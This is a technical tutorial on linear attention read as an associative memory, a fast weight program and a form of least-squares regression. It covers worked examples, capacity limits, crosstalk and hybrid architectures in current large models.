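# Linear attention as a fast weight programmer updating an associative memory

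## Attention, associative memory and least squares

Linear attention lets a neural network carry information from earlier parts of a text to later parts. It is a simplified form of attention, the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. An ordinary attention layer keeps a separate entry for every token (a word or a piece of one) it has processed, and compares each new token with all of them. A linear attention layer instead keeps one matrix of fixed size and adds to it at every token.

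That matrix is an associative memory, a store that takes a key and returns the value filed under it. It is also a set of weights that one network writes for another while both are running, which is called fast weight programming. It can also be viewed as a small linear model fitted to the text during processing. All three descriptions apply to the same numbers, though they developed in separate literatures with different vocabularies.

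### Keys, values and queries

Inside a language model each token is a vector, a list of numbers $x_t$, where $t$ is the token's position. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three trained matrices and so obtains three new vectors:

$$k_t = W^K x_t, \qquad v_t = W^V x_t, \qquad q_t = W^Q x_t$$

The key $k_t$ labels the token's entry in memory, the value $v_t$ is the entry's content, and the query $q_t$ is used to look up other entries. Training does not force a key to correspond to a concept that a person would recognise.

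Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, break softmax attention into steps. The layer first takes the dot product of the current query with every key so far: it multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which gives a large score when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

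$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(k_j^\top q_t)} \, v_i$$

(Working layers also divide the scores by the square root of the key's length in entries, which changes nothing essential. They run several copies of the operation side by side, the heads, each with its own keys, values and queries. One head is enough to understand the mechanism.)

Suppose a text has two tokens. The first has key (1, 0) and value 1, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The query (1, 0) scores 1 against the first key and 0.6 against the second. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, so the output is 1.40. A query ten times as long, (10, 0), scores 10 and 6. The weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 1.02, close to the first key's value. The exponential therefore lets a layer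 retrieve one value out of many with little contribution from the others, provided that training has made the queries and keys long enough.

The layer has to store every key and value and compare every new query with all of them, so the work for a whole text grows with the square of its length. Park, Cui and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, point out in *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) that these storage and time requirements have begun to cause problems now that models handle contexts of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

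Linear attention drops the exponential and uses plain dot products of keys and queries as scores, sometimes after applying a feature map $\phi$ to both. The original linear transformer still divided each output by the sum of the scores. Many later versions omit this denominator, and "linear attention" without further qualification refers to these. Because there is no exponential, the layer can rearrange the computation to sum over the past once and keep the result as a matrix.

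### Memories made of outer products

The building block of that matrix is the outer product. A column vector $v$ times a row vector $k^\top$ gives a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a k_b$. For $v = (2, 1)$ and $k = (0.6, 0.8)$:

$$v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the key (0.6, 0.8) returns the value (2, 1). Multiplying it by (0.8, −0.6), a vector at right angles to the key, gives (0, 0). In general $(v k^\top) q = v \, (k^\top q)$, so a single outer product acts as a memory with one entry and returns the stored value scaled by the dot product of the key and the query $q$.

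To store more pairs, one adds their outer products into the same matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W q = \sum_i v_i \, (k_i^\top q)$$

If the keys have length one and are mutually orthogonal, a query equal to one of them returns exactly its value, because its dot product with every other key is zero. At most $d$ keys of dimension $d$ can be mutually orthogonal. With more than $d$ keys, some are not orthogonal to each other, and looking up one of those returns its value plus scaled copies of other values, an error called crosstalk.

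The two-token text above shows this crosstalk. The values there are single numbers, so the memory has one row: $W = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$. Querying with the first key gives 2.2 instead of the stored value, 1. The extra 1.2 is the second value, 2, times the overlap of 0.6. Querying with the second key gives 2.6 instead of 2. *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on improving a current linear attention layer, attributes two weaknesses to the additive memory. One is crosstalk, and the other is that each write does not depend on what the matrix already returns for that key. If the first pair occurs again, the memory becomes (3.2, 1.6) and the result for the first key rises to 3.2, although the text has supplied no new information.

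### Slow weights, fast weights and where they came from

Memories of this kind are decades older than transformers. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trace them through Karl Steinbuch's 1961 work and Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 work, which Irie and Gershman identify as the "correlation matrix memory". In those systems, a designer chose the patterns and a fixed rule associated them, so the system could not learn which patterns were worth storing.

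In a separate line of work, researchers asked whether a network's weights had to stay fixed after training. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that a connection's effective strength could be a slow weight multiplied by a fast, context-dependent one. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut instead added the two weights and trained both by the same procedure at different speeds. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991 and 1992 combined the two lines of work. In it, one network learns by gradient descent which pair of vectors to output at each time step, and the outer product of those vectors changes the weights of a second network.

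The matrices $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^Q$ hold the slow weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every token and every user when the finished model runs. The entries of $W_t$ are fast weights because they start at zero when the text begins and change after each token. Both kinds of weights form matrices that multiply vectors. The outer product lets the slow network control the fast matrix with few outputs. With keys and values of 128 entries each, the slow network has to output only 256 numbers to alter all 16,384 entries of the fast matrix.

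Jimmy Ba and colleagues connected this idea to attention in 2016, for a recurrent network whose hidden state served as both key and value. In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues started instead from the transformer, replaced the exponential with a feature map, and derived a form that processes tokens one by one with a fixed-size state. Schlag and colleagues then stated the general equivalence that, apart from the denominator, linear transformers are the fast weight programmers of the early 1990s. Irie and Gershman note that the algebra is the same as in a 1964 derivation by Mark Aizerman and colleagues, who showed that a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) has a second form that compares inputs with stored examples.

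Schmidhuber co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Irie co-wrote both it and the later primer, so this history comes largely from people with a stake in it. Who deserves how much credit is debatable, but anyone can verify the equivalence in a few lines.

### Least squares and gradient descent

The third reading of the matrix needs two standard tools. Linear least squares starts from pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ and looks for the matrix $W$ that best predicts each $v_i$ from its $k_i$, where "best" means the smallest total squared error:

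$$L(W) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i | v_i - W k_i |^2$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero, which gives $\sum_i (v_i - W k_i) k_i^\top = 0$. Moving the terms that contain $W$ to one side yields $W C_t = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, where $C_t = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ is the key matrix. It records how often the keys point in each direction and how much they overlap. The solution is

$$W^* = \Big( \sum_i v_i k_i^\top \Big) \, C_t^{-1}$$

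The factor in brackets is the outer-product memory. Least squares then multiplies it by the inverse of the key matrix, and this takes the overlap back out. For the two-token text,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $(2.2, 1.6)\, C^{-1} = (1, 1.75)$. This row returns exactly 1 for the key (1, 0) and exactly 2 for the key (0.6, 0.8), with no crosstalk. The inverse exists only when the keys between them cover every direction. Early in a text they do not, many matrices fit the pairs equally well, and the usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C_t$ before inverting.

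Gradient descent reaches the same solution without inverting anything. It starts from some $W$, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves a short way along it:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_i (v_i - W k_i) \, k_i^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each term is an outer product of an error and a key. In the example, starting from zero with $\eta = 0.5$, the first step is in the direction (2.2, 1.6), the row that the associative memory holds, and gives (1.1, 0.8). The loss drops from 2.5 to 0.25. A second step gives (1.26, 1.08) and a loss of about 0.11, and further steps approach (1, 1.75). With $\eta$ above 1.25, each step would overshoot by more than the last. One can also take a step on a single pair as soon as it arrives and then discard the pair, which suits a layer that processes text token by token.

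### Current models and what the matrix offers an interpreter

Early linear transformers performed much worse than ordinary ones, and for some years they mattered mostly to specialists. By late 2026 their descendants were in several of the largest open models. Park and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, which uses Mamba-2 layers; Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.8, which use Gated DeltaNet; and Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Kimi K3, which use Kimi Delta Attention. Mamba-2 shrinks the memory by a decay factor before each write. Gated DeltaNet does this too, and writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over the decay. None of these models uses the purely additive layer, so exact statements about that layer need correcting before they apply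 to any of them.

These models also keep some ordinary attention. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement of July 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* (2026) that 69 of K3's layers use linear attention, as do 69 of the 92 layers in the largest Qwen3.8. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) compared this kind of mixture with the alternatives in models of 25 billion parameters. Models with Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for full attention throughout and 51.2% for a mixture of full attention and layers that attended only to the last 128 tokens. The team cautions that the comparison does not isolate which component caused the gain. It keeps full attention in every fourth layer because a memory of fixed size cannot reproduce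 token-by-token lookup exactly.

A bare linear attention head is attractive for interpretability because everything it carries forward from the past is in one matrix, which has a fixed size and changes by a known formula. The head's output is a sum of stored values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query, so one can calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for tracing a model's output back to its input tokens, uses this structure in Gated DeltaNet. It follows influence from a readout into the memory, backwards through each update, and out to the keys, values and gates that earlier tokens produced. With gates, unlike in the bare layer, the same change in a readout can be split into contributions in more than one way, and DeltaTrace averages two of these splits.

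Working models also store slightly more than one matrix. The original linear transformer keeps a running sum of keys for its denominator, and Qwen's layers pass keys, values and queries through a short convolution, a filter that mixes in the last few tokens and so has a small memory of its own.

Knowing the size of a memory matrix does not make its contents easy to read. In ordinary attention, a researcher can hide a sentence from later tokens by masking its positions. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) applied such masks to Qwen3.8-27B, which has 16 full-attention layers and 48 DeltaNet layers. The masks blocked later reads in the full-attention layers, but the DeltaNet layers kept whatever they had already absorbed, because their memories do not store a sentence at positions that can be masked. In a purely additive layer, one could undo a token's write exactly by subtracting its outer product,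 although the keys and values of later tokens may already depend on that token's content.

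## Rewriting linear attention as a matrix memory

Without the softmax, a layer that keeps a list of keys and values computes the same outputs as one that keeps only the outer-product matrix, because matrix multiplication is associative.

### From a list of pairs to one matrix

Irie and Gershman place the keys of the first $t$ tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_t$, and the values as the columns of a matrix $V_t$. Both matrices gain a column at every token. Softmax attention is then

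$$y_t = V_t \, \mathrm{softmax}(K_t^\top q_t)$$

The product $K_t^\top q_t$ is a column of $t$ scores, one for each token so far. Removing the softmax leaves a product of three factors, and the brackets can move:

$$y_t = V_t \, (K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top) \, q_t$$

With the brackets on the right-hand pair, the layer scores every key against the query and then adds up the values. With the brackets on the left-hand pair, it combines keys and values before any query comes into play. A product of this form is a sum of outer products, one for each pair of columns:

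$$V_t K_t^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top = W_t$$

Splitting off the last term of the sum gives the recurrence:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

The matrix $V_t K_t^\top$ is the outer-product memory, which is written to once per token and read with the query. In softmax attention, $V_t$ and $K_t^\top$ can't be multiplied first, because the softmax must be applied to the scores before $V_t$ multiplies them, and the scores can't be computed without the query.

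We can check this with the two-token text from the previous section, which has the pairs (1, 0) → 1 and (0.6, 0.8) → 2. For the query (1, 0), the list gives $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.6 = 2.2$. Multiplying the matrix $W = (2.2, 1.6)$ by the query also gives 2.2.

With keys and values of 128 entries, scoring the list at token 100,000 and summing the values takes about 25.6 million multiplications. Updating and reading the matrix takes about 33,000 at every token. Using the list takes fewer multiplications only for roughly the first 128 tokens.

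Training software mixes the two routes. It cuts a text into chunks, carries the matrix from one chunk to the next, and compares keys and queries directly within a chunk. In Irie and Gershman's notation the outputs of chunk $n$ are

$$Y_n = W_n Q_n + V_n \, (K_n^\top Q_n \odot M)$$

where $W_n$ is the memory at the start of the chunk, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M$ holds a one wherever the key comes no later than the query and a zero elsewhere. The first term reads the matrix and the second scores a short list. Adding them gives the right answer only because both are the same function, up to the rounding of computer arithmetic.

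Because of this equivalence, a layer that stores every key and value but reads them with plain dot products can do no more than a fixed-size matrix. Irie and Gershman conclude that ordinary attention gets its power from the softmax, which helps it discriminate between many stored items.

### When the equivalence is exact

This rewriting requires four conditions. The layer must not apply softmax or any other nonlinear function to the scores. It must not divide the output by the attention denominator, because dividing would leave $W_t$ unchanged but rescale each output by a different amount. The sum must run in causal order over the tokens up to and including the current one, so the layer writes the current pair before it reads. If it reads first, the output is $W_{t-1} q_t$, which omits the current token's value. Finally, the memory must start at zero, because a nonzero starting matrix $W_0$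 adds $W_0 q_t$, which comes from no token, to every output.

The usual scaling of the scores by a constant does no harm, since one can absorb it into the query.

The layer of the 1990s was almost this one. Schlag and colleagues write it as

$$W_t = \sigma(W_{t-1} + a_t b_t^\top), \qquad y_t = W_t x_t$$

where slow weights compute $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the input $x_t$. In today's terms $a_t$ is the value and $b_t$ the key. The system passed the whole fast matrix through an activation function $\sigma$ after each write, and it used the input itself as the query. To get linear attention, one removes $\sigma$ and adds a trained query matrix. The activation function is the more consequential difference. If $\sigma$ is anything but a linear function, $W_t$ stops being a sum of outer products, and there is no list of dot-product scores to regroup it into.

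### Adding a feature map

The same steps go through with a feature map $\phi$. The score becomes $\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)$, and

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \, \phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t) = W_t \, \phi(q_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t \, \phi(k_t)^\top$$

If $\phi$ maps a key with $d$ entries to one with $L$ entries, the matrix has $L$ columns instead of $d$, and nothing else changes. A statement about the plain layer therefore also holds for a layer with a feature map once $\phi(k)$ replaces the key.

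Researchers have chosen $\phi$ for different purposes. The original linear transformer of 2020 used ELU + 1, which replaces a positive entry $x$ with $x + 1$ and any other entry with $e^x$. This keeps all scores positive, as the denominator requires, and does not change the number of entries. It also makes keys point in more similar directions. The two example keys become (2, 1) and (1.6, 1.8), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.6 to about 0.93.

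*Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) instead approximated the softmax's exponential. If $\omega$ is a random vector with standard normal entries, the expected value of $e^{\omega^\top k - |k|^2/2} \cdot e^{\omega^\top q - |q|^2/2}$ is exactly $e^{k^\top q}$. Each draw of $\omega$ supplies one feature that depends only on the key and one that depends only on the query, as the regrouping requires. The approximation is right on average for any number of draws, but noisy when there are few. In a 2021 English-to-German translation test, Schlag and colleagues found that a Performer with 512 features matched an ordinary transformer at 27.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while one with 64 features scored 24.4. Irie and Gershman later concluded that such approximations do not work well in practice.

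Schlag and colleagues proposed a third kind of map, which spreads keys apart. In two dimensions it produces four features, one for each quadrant, and only the feature for the key's quadrant is above zero. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.28, but their feature vectors, (0.48, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.48, 0, 0), have a dot product of zero. Two keys in the same quadrant, however, have parallel feature vectors.

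Current layers mostly transform keys and queries in a simpler way. For error-correcting layers, Irie and Gershman recommend applying the SiLU, a smooth elementwise function, to each key and query and then scaling the result to length one.

### Why softmax has no finite matrix

No feature map with a finite number of features reproduces the exponential exactly. If the keys are one-dimensional, with values $0, 1, \dots, n-1$, and the queries are the same, then the table of softmax scores before normalization has $e^{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. This is a Vandermonde matrix, and its rank is $n$ because the numbers $1, e, e^2, \dots$ are all different. Any feature map with $L$ features produces a table of rank at most $L$, so at least one score is wrong when $n > L$.

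*Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) shows that a finite number of features limits how well linear attention can approximate softmax. It defines the capacity of an attention function as the largest number of tokens for which some choice of keys and queries brings the table of attention weights arbitrarily close to the identity, so that each query puts nearly all its weight on its own token. With $L$ features, the capacity is at most $L$, and for $N$ tokens the squared errors in the table add up to at least $N - L$. Dividing by the attention denominator does not help, because it only rescales the rows and leaves the rank unchanged. Softmax has infinite capacity once keys have two entries. If any number of keys are spaced evenly around a circle, lengthening the queries that point at them makes the exponential concentrate the weight on the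 nearest key.

What an exact matrix would look like follows from the power series of the exponential:

$$e^{k^\top q} = 1 + k^\top q + \frac{(k^\top q)^2}{2} + \frac{(k^\top q)^3}{6} + \dots$$

The $n$-th power of a dot product is itself a dot product between two vectors of $d^n$ entries, one listing all products of $n$ entries of the key and the other listing the same products for the query. *GatedFWA* (2025) stacks these vectors for all $n$ into one infinitely long feature vector. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, read the series as infinitely many matrix memories running in parallel, each larger than the one before and with a smaller weight. Plain linear attention is the memory for $n = 1$. For keys and values of 128 entries, that memory has 16,384 numbers, the next has about 2.1 million, and the one after that has about 268 million.

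A layer would need more of these memories the more sharply it attends. For a score of 0.6, the terms of the exponential's power series up to the cube add up to 1.816, and the exponential is 1.822. For a score of 10, they add up to about 228, and the exponential is about 22,026. Linear attention therefore differs most from softmax attention in sharp lookups, where softmax is most useful.

Replacing the matrix with a cleverer data structure would not avoid this limit either. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that any algorithm computing softmax attention over $n$ tokens needs memory proportional to $nd$ bits, provided the key dimension $d$ is at least a constant times $\log n$. Their proof uses the algorithm to store an arbitrary table of zeros and ones. One person feeds in $n$ nearly orthogonal keys, with the rows of the table as values,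 and passes only the algorithm's memory to a second person. The second person enters a query vector of large norm in the direction of one of the keys. Softmax puts nearly all its weight on that key's value, so the second person can read any chosen bit of the table from the output. The memory must therefore have held the whole table. The bound also holds for algorithms that only approximate the correct output. However, this is a worst-case bound, and the keys and values of a trained model may well be more compressible than an arbitrary table.

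### Stored value and crosstalk

Expanding the sum for a query equal to one of the stored keys, $k_j$, separates what the layer should return from what it should not:

$$W k_j = v_j \, |k_j|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \, (k_i^\top k_j)$$

The first term is the stored value, scaled by the squared length of its key. The sum is the crosstalk. In the two-pair example the outputs split as follows:

| Query | Stored value | Crosstalk | Output |
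| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 2.6 |

The overlap is the same in both rows, but the error in each answer is proportional to the other pair's value. The answer for the first key is more than twice the correct value, while the answer for the second is 30% too high. Rounding each answer to the nearer stored value would give 2 both times.

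The matrix still contains the pair (1, 0) → 1. The query (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so it returns exactly $2.2 - 1.2 = 1$. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) states that a lossless readout requires a query orthogonal to the keys of all the other pairs. Finding such a query requires knowing those keys, but the slow weights compute the query from the current token's vector, and a layer that looks up a value by its key has only that key to use.

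### How many pairs fit

Since at most $d$ keys can be mutually orthogonal, a layer with 128-entry keys can store at most 128 pairs without crosstalk. Schlag and colleagues take $d$ as the capacity of linear attention, or the number of features $L$ when there is a feature map. Beyond this capacity, the retrieved values gradually become less accurate, but no pair is lost all at once.

Real keys are rarely orthogonal, and random ones give a more useful yardstick. Fix a key of length one. Its squared dot products with the $d$ axes of any coordinate system add up to one, so by symmetry its squared dot product with a random unit key averages $1/d$. If the values also have length one, and the keys are independent, the contributions of the other $n-1$ pairs add up like steps of a random walk:

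$$\text{average squared length of the crosstalk} = \frac{n-1}{d}$$

With $d = 128$, the crosstalk is about as long as the stored value once 128 other pairs are in the memory. With 1,000 pairs it is 2.8 times as long.

For keys that are not random, one can measure the overlaps and use them directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, do so for memories whose keys pass through random features. For values in unrelated directions, they predict the cosine between the retrieved vector and the correct value as

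$$\Big[\, 1 + \frac{N-1}{L} + \sum_{j \neq i} K_{ij}^2 \,\Big]^{-1/2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $L$ the number of random features and $K_{ij}$ the similarity of keys $i$ and $j$ that the features approximate. The middle term is noise from the approximation, which shrinks as features are added. The last term comes from real similarity between the keys, so adding features does not remove it. With no fitted constants, the predictions closely matched retrieval from memories filled with image representations, including those of medical scans.

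The plain layer with unit keys has no random features, so only the sum of squared overlaps remains. For random keys, this sum averages $(n-1)/d$, as above. A cosine of 0.95 then requires about nine dimensions per stored pair, so a layer with $d = 128$ can store only about 14 pairs at that accuracy. Keys spread out as evenly as possible do better than random ones. For such keys, crosstalk overtakes the stored value when the number of pairs reaches twice the key dimension, according to *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026).

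All of these limits grow in proportion to $d$, although the matrix has $d^2$ entries, because they assume the model must recover the value vector itself. Often a model needs less, because a later step compares the retrieved vector with a list of candidates and takes the best match. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, for $n$ pairs of random vectors with the $n$ stored values as the candidates. A crosstalk vector of length $\sqrt{n/d}$ points in no particular direction, so its dot product with any one candidate is smaller than its length by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which makes it around $\sqrt{n}/d$. The correct candidate scores about 1. For 1,000 pairs and $d = 128$, a typical wrong candidate's score has a magnitude of around 0.25, even though the crosstalk vector is much longer than the stored value.

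The memory must score the right candidate above every wrong one, and the largest of many wrong scores adds a logarithmic factor to the size it needs. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for large $n$ and $d$, the outer-product memory returns the right candidate for every key when $d^2$ exceeds $8 n \ln n$, and that no $d \times d$ matrix can do so when $d^2$ is below $2 n \ln n$. If we apply these limits directly to $d = 128$, the outer-product memory can hold about 350 pairs, and no matrix of that size can hold more than about 1,160.

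So the same matrix of 16,384 numbers holds 14 pairs if the keys are random and the retrieved vectors must be nearly correct, 128 if the keys are ideal and the vectors must be perfect, and 350 if the retrieved vector only has to identify the right item in a list.

### Retrieval experiments, then and now

Schlag and colleagues tested the orthogonality limit in 2021 with a small synthetic task, which is now mainly of historical interest. Each sequence listed between 20 and 600 key-value pairs, with every key appearing once. The model then received one of the keys as a query and had to output its value. Each value was a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere, so the values were orthogonal. The models learned the key representations. All models used keys with 64 entries and differed only in their attention function. Training stopped when the squared error fell below 0.001 or had not improved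 for 1,000 steps.

The layer with ELU + 1, whose limit is 64 pairs, started to make errors at about 60. Three versions of the quadrant map, with 128, 256 and 384 features, started to make errors as the number of pairs approached the number of features. The Performer never reached zero error, even with 512 random features. Softmax attention did best, though it had difficulty converging fully above 500 pairs.

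The results agree closely with the theory because of how the task was designed. Training could move the keys towards orthogonality, which let the layers get near their limits. Random keys would have produced large errors well before that. The task also measured squared error, so the layers had to reproduce the value vector itself, and under that criterion the number of dimensions sets the limit.

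Measured capacity is different in experiments that count the best match as the answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to recall many pairs from one sequence, where each answer is a token from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention recalled about $S/32$ pairs, where $S$ is the total number of entries in the layer's memory matrices. For example, four heads with 16-by-16 matrices, which have 1,024 entries in total, recalled about 32 pairs. Quadrupling $S$ roughly quadrupled the number of pairs recalled, while changing the number of heads or the size of the rest of the model at a fixed $S$ had much less effect. Accuracy fell smoothly as the sequences got longer.

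Barnfield and colleagues' result would suggest growth in proportion to the number of entries, apart from the logarithm. The logarithm may also be visible in Lindqvist and Orvieto's results. When they enlarged the vocabulary fourfold, the ratio went from $S/32$ to $S/36$, a change of about 12%, compared with about 15% for a purely logarithmic dependence. The comparison is loose because the theory assumes random vectors, whereas the models learned theirs.

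They then scaled the memory up to the size used in one layer of their language models. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, a single linear attention layer retrieved 3,018 of them, and a layer with error-correcting updates retrieved 3,442. These layers were trained only for recall, and ordinary language model training produces much weaker recall. When a pretrained model with error-correcting layers was asked to continue a repeated passage of 2,048 tokens, it predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, while a comparable softmax model predicted 95%. After further training on copying, the linear model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, with a memory of the same size. So when a trained linear layer fails to recall something, its memory may be full, or it may not have learned to produce suitable keys and queries.

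### What the matrix does not preserve

An interpreter who has only a layer's matrix cannot work out which keys and values produced it. The example's matrix (2.2, 1.6) could have come from the text's two key-value pairs, from key (1, 0) with value 2.2 and key (0, 1) with value 1.6, or from the single key (2.2, 1.6) with value 1. All three histories give the same output for every later query.

The ambiguity begins with the first write. Doubling a value and halving its key leaves the outer product as it was. With several pairs, one can also mix them: for any invertible $t \times t$ matrix $A$,

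$$V_t K_t^\top = (V_t A)(K_t A^{-\top})^\top$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse, so the columns of $V_t A$ and $K_t A^{-\top}$ form another list of $t$ pairs with the same sum. Two writes with the same key and opposite values cancel and leave no sign that either took place. The rank of $W_t$ does give a lower bound on the number of writes, since each adds at most one to it, but that bound can never exceed $d$.

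This limits what we can learn from standard matrix decompositions. The singular value decomposition, for instance, expresses $W_t$ as a sum of at most $d$ outer products with orthogonal keys and orthogonal values. These compactly describe what the memory does to queries, but there is no reason to expect any of them to match a token in the text. To find how much a token contributed to an output, one has to run the model on the text and record the keys and values as they appear.

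The memory doesn't record the order of the writes either, because addition gives the same result in any order. Processing the two example pairs in reverse still gives (2.2, 1.6). Any information about position must therefore be in the keys and values before the layer writes them. *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that, unless the layer applies a decay that shrinks older writes, linear attention depends on positional encodings, which are signals about position that the model adds to its token vectors.

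Token order can affect a model's outputs even though it doesn't change the final matrix. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) shows that attention restricted to earlier tokens is sensitive to order even without positional encodings, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose each token in the example queries the memory with its own key right after writing. In the original order, the token with key (1, 0) gets 1 and then the token with key (0.6, 0.8) gets 2.6. In reverse order, the token with key (0.6, 0.8) gets 2 and then the token with key (1, 0) gets 2.2. The final matrices are identical, but the tokens have received different outputs, and the next layer computes its keys and values from those outputs.

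## Identifying the regression that the additive update performs

In the two-pair example, least squares fits both pairs exactly, but linear attention fits neither. Many papers still describe linear attention as regression on the context. They may mean that each write is a gradient step on a particular loss, that the whole memory is the result of one gradient step on the squared loss, or that the memory is the least-squares solution with one factor left out. All three are exactly true of the bare layer, but none implies that the layer fits its pairs.

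The difference comes down to one term of the squared loss. For a single pair,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} |v - W k|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} |v|^2 \; - \; v^\top W k \; + \; \tfrac{1}{2} |W k|^2$$

The first term does not depend on $W$. The second decreases as the prediction $Wk$ extends further in the direction of the value. The third penalises long predictions and is the only one that keeps $W$ from growing without limit. The gradient of the whole expression is $-v k^\top + W k k^\top$, but the additive update subtracts only $-v k^\top$. The three descriptions explain the missing $W k k^\top$ differently.

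### A loss with no error in it

The simplest way to account for the missing part is to drop the third term from the loss. Irie and Gershman tabulate a range of fast weight layers together with the loss that each update reduces. For the additive layer they give the inner-product loss

$$\ell_t(W) = - v_t^\top W k_t$$

Its derivative with respect to the entry of $W$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is minus the product of entry $a$ of $v_t$ and entry $b$ of $k_t$, so the gradient is $-v_t k_t^\top$. A gradient descent step of size 1 from $W_{t-1}$ gives $W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$. The gradient does not depend on $W$, so the step adds the same term whatever the memory already contains.

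The additive update's loss is linear in the memory and so has no finite minimiser, as Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) calls it an "unbounded correlation objective", and *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) calls it a negative correlation loss. Both papers connect it with memories that keep growing and with interference over long contexts.

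The table compares the two losses on the example, each summed over both pairs. After the two writes with step size $\eta$, the memory is $\eta\,(2.2, 1.6)$.

| Memory | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0.6, 0.8) | Squared loss | Inner-product loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Step size 0.5, (1.1, 0.8) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.25 | −3.7 |
| Step size 0.64, (1.40, 1.02) | 1.40 | 1.66 | 0.14 | −4.7 |
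| Step size 1, (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | −7.4 |
| Step size 2, (4.4, 3.2) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10.9 | −14.8 |
| Least squares, (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

The row that answers both queries perfectly has a higher inner-product loss than the linear attention row. Doubling the linear attention row lowers the loss further, even though its answers are then more than twice as large as they should be. A low inner-product loss shows that predictions point along their values, but not whether they are the right size.

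### One step from an empty memory

The second description keeps the whole squared loss but evaluates its gradient only where the troublesome part is zero. Over all pairs so far, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_t(W) = W C_t - \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top$$

where $C_t$ is the key matrix. At $W = 0$ the first part vanishes. One gradient step of size 1 from there lands exactly on $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, the linear attention memory. This is full-batch gradient descent, since every pair contributes to the same step.

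Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive linear attention this way. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, prove the same equivalence for what they call test-time training layers, whose memory is a small model that trains on the text as the layer processes it. Their theorem uses a step size of 1/2 because their loss lacks the factor 1/2, which doubles the gradient. An earlier paper with the same title (2023) has the result with a step size of 1.

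In the example, a step of size 1 overshoots. It leaves a loss of 0.9, which is half the sum of the squares of the crosstalk terms 1.2 and 0.6. A step of size 0.5 would leave a loss of 0.25, and the best step size, about 0.64, would still leave 0.14.

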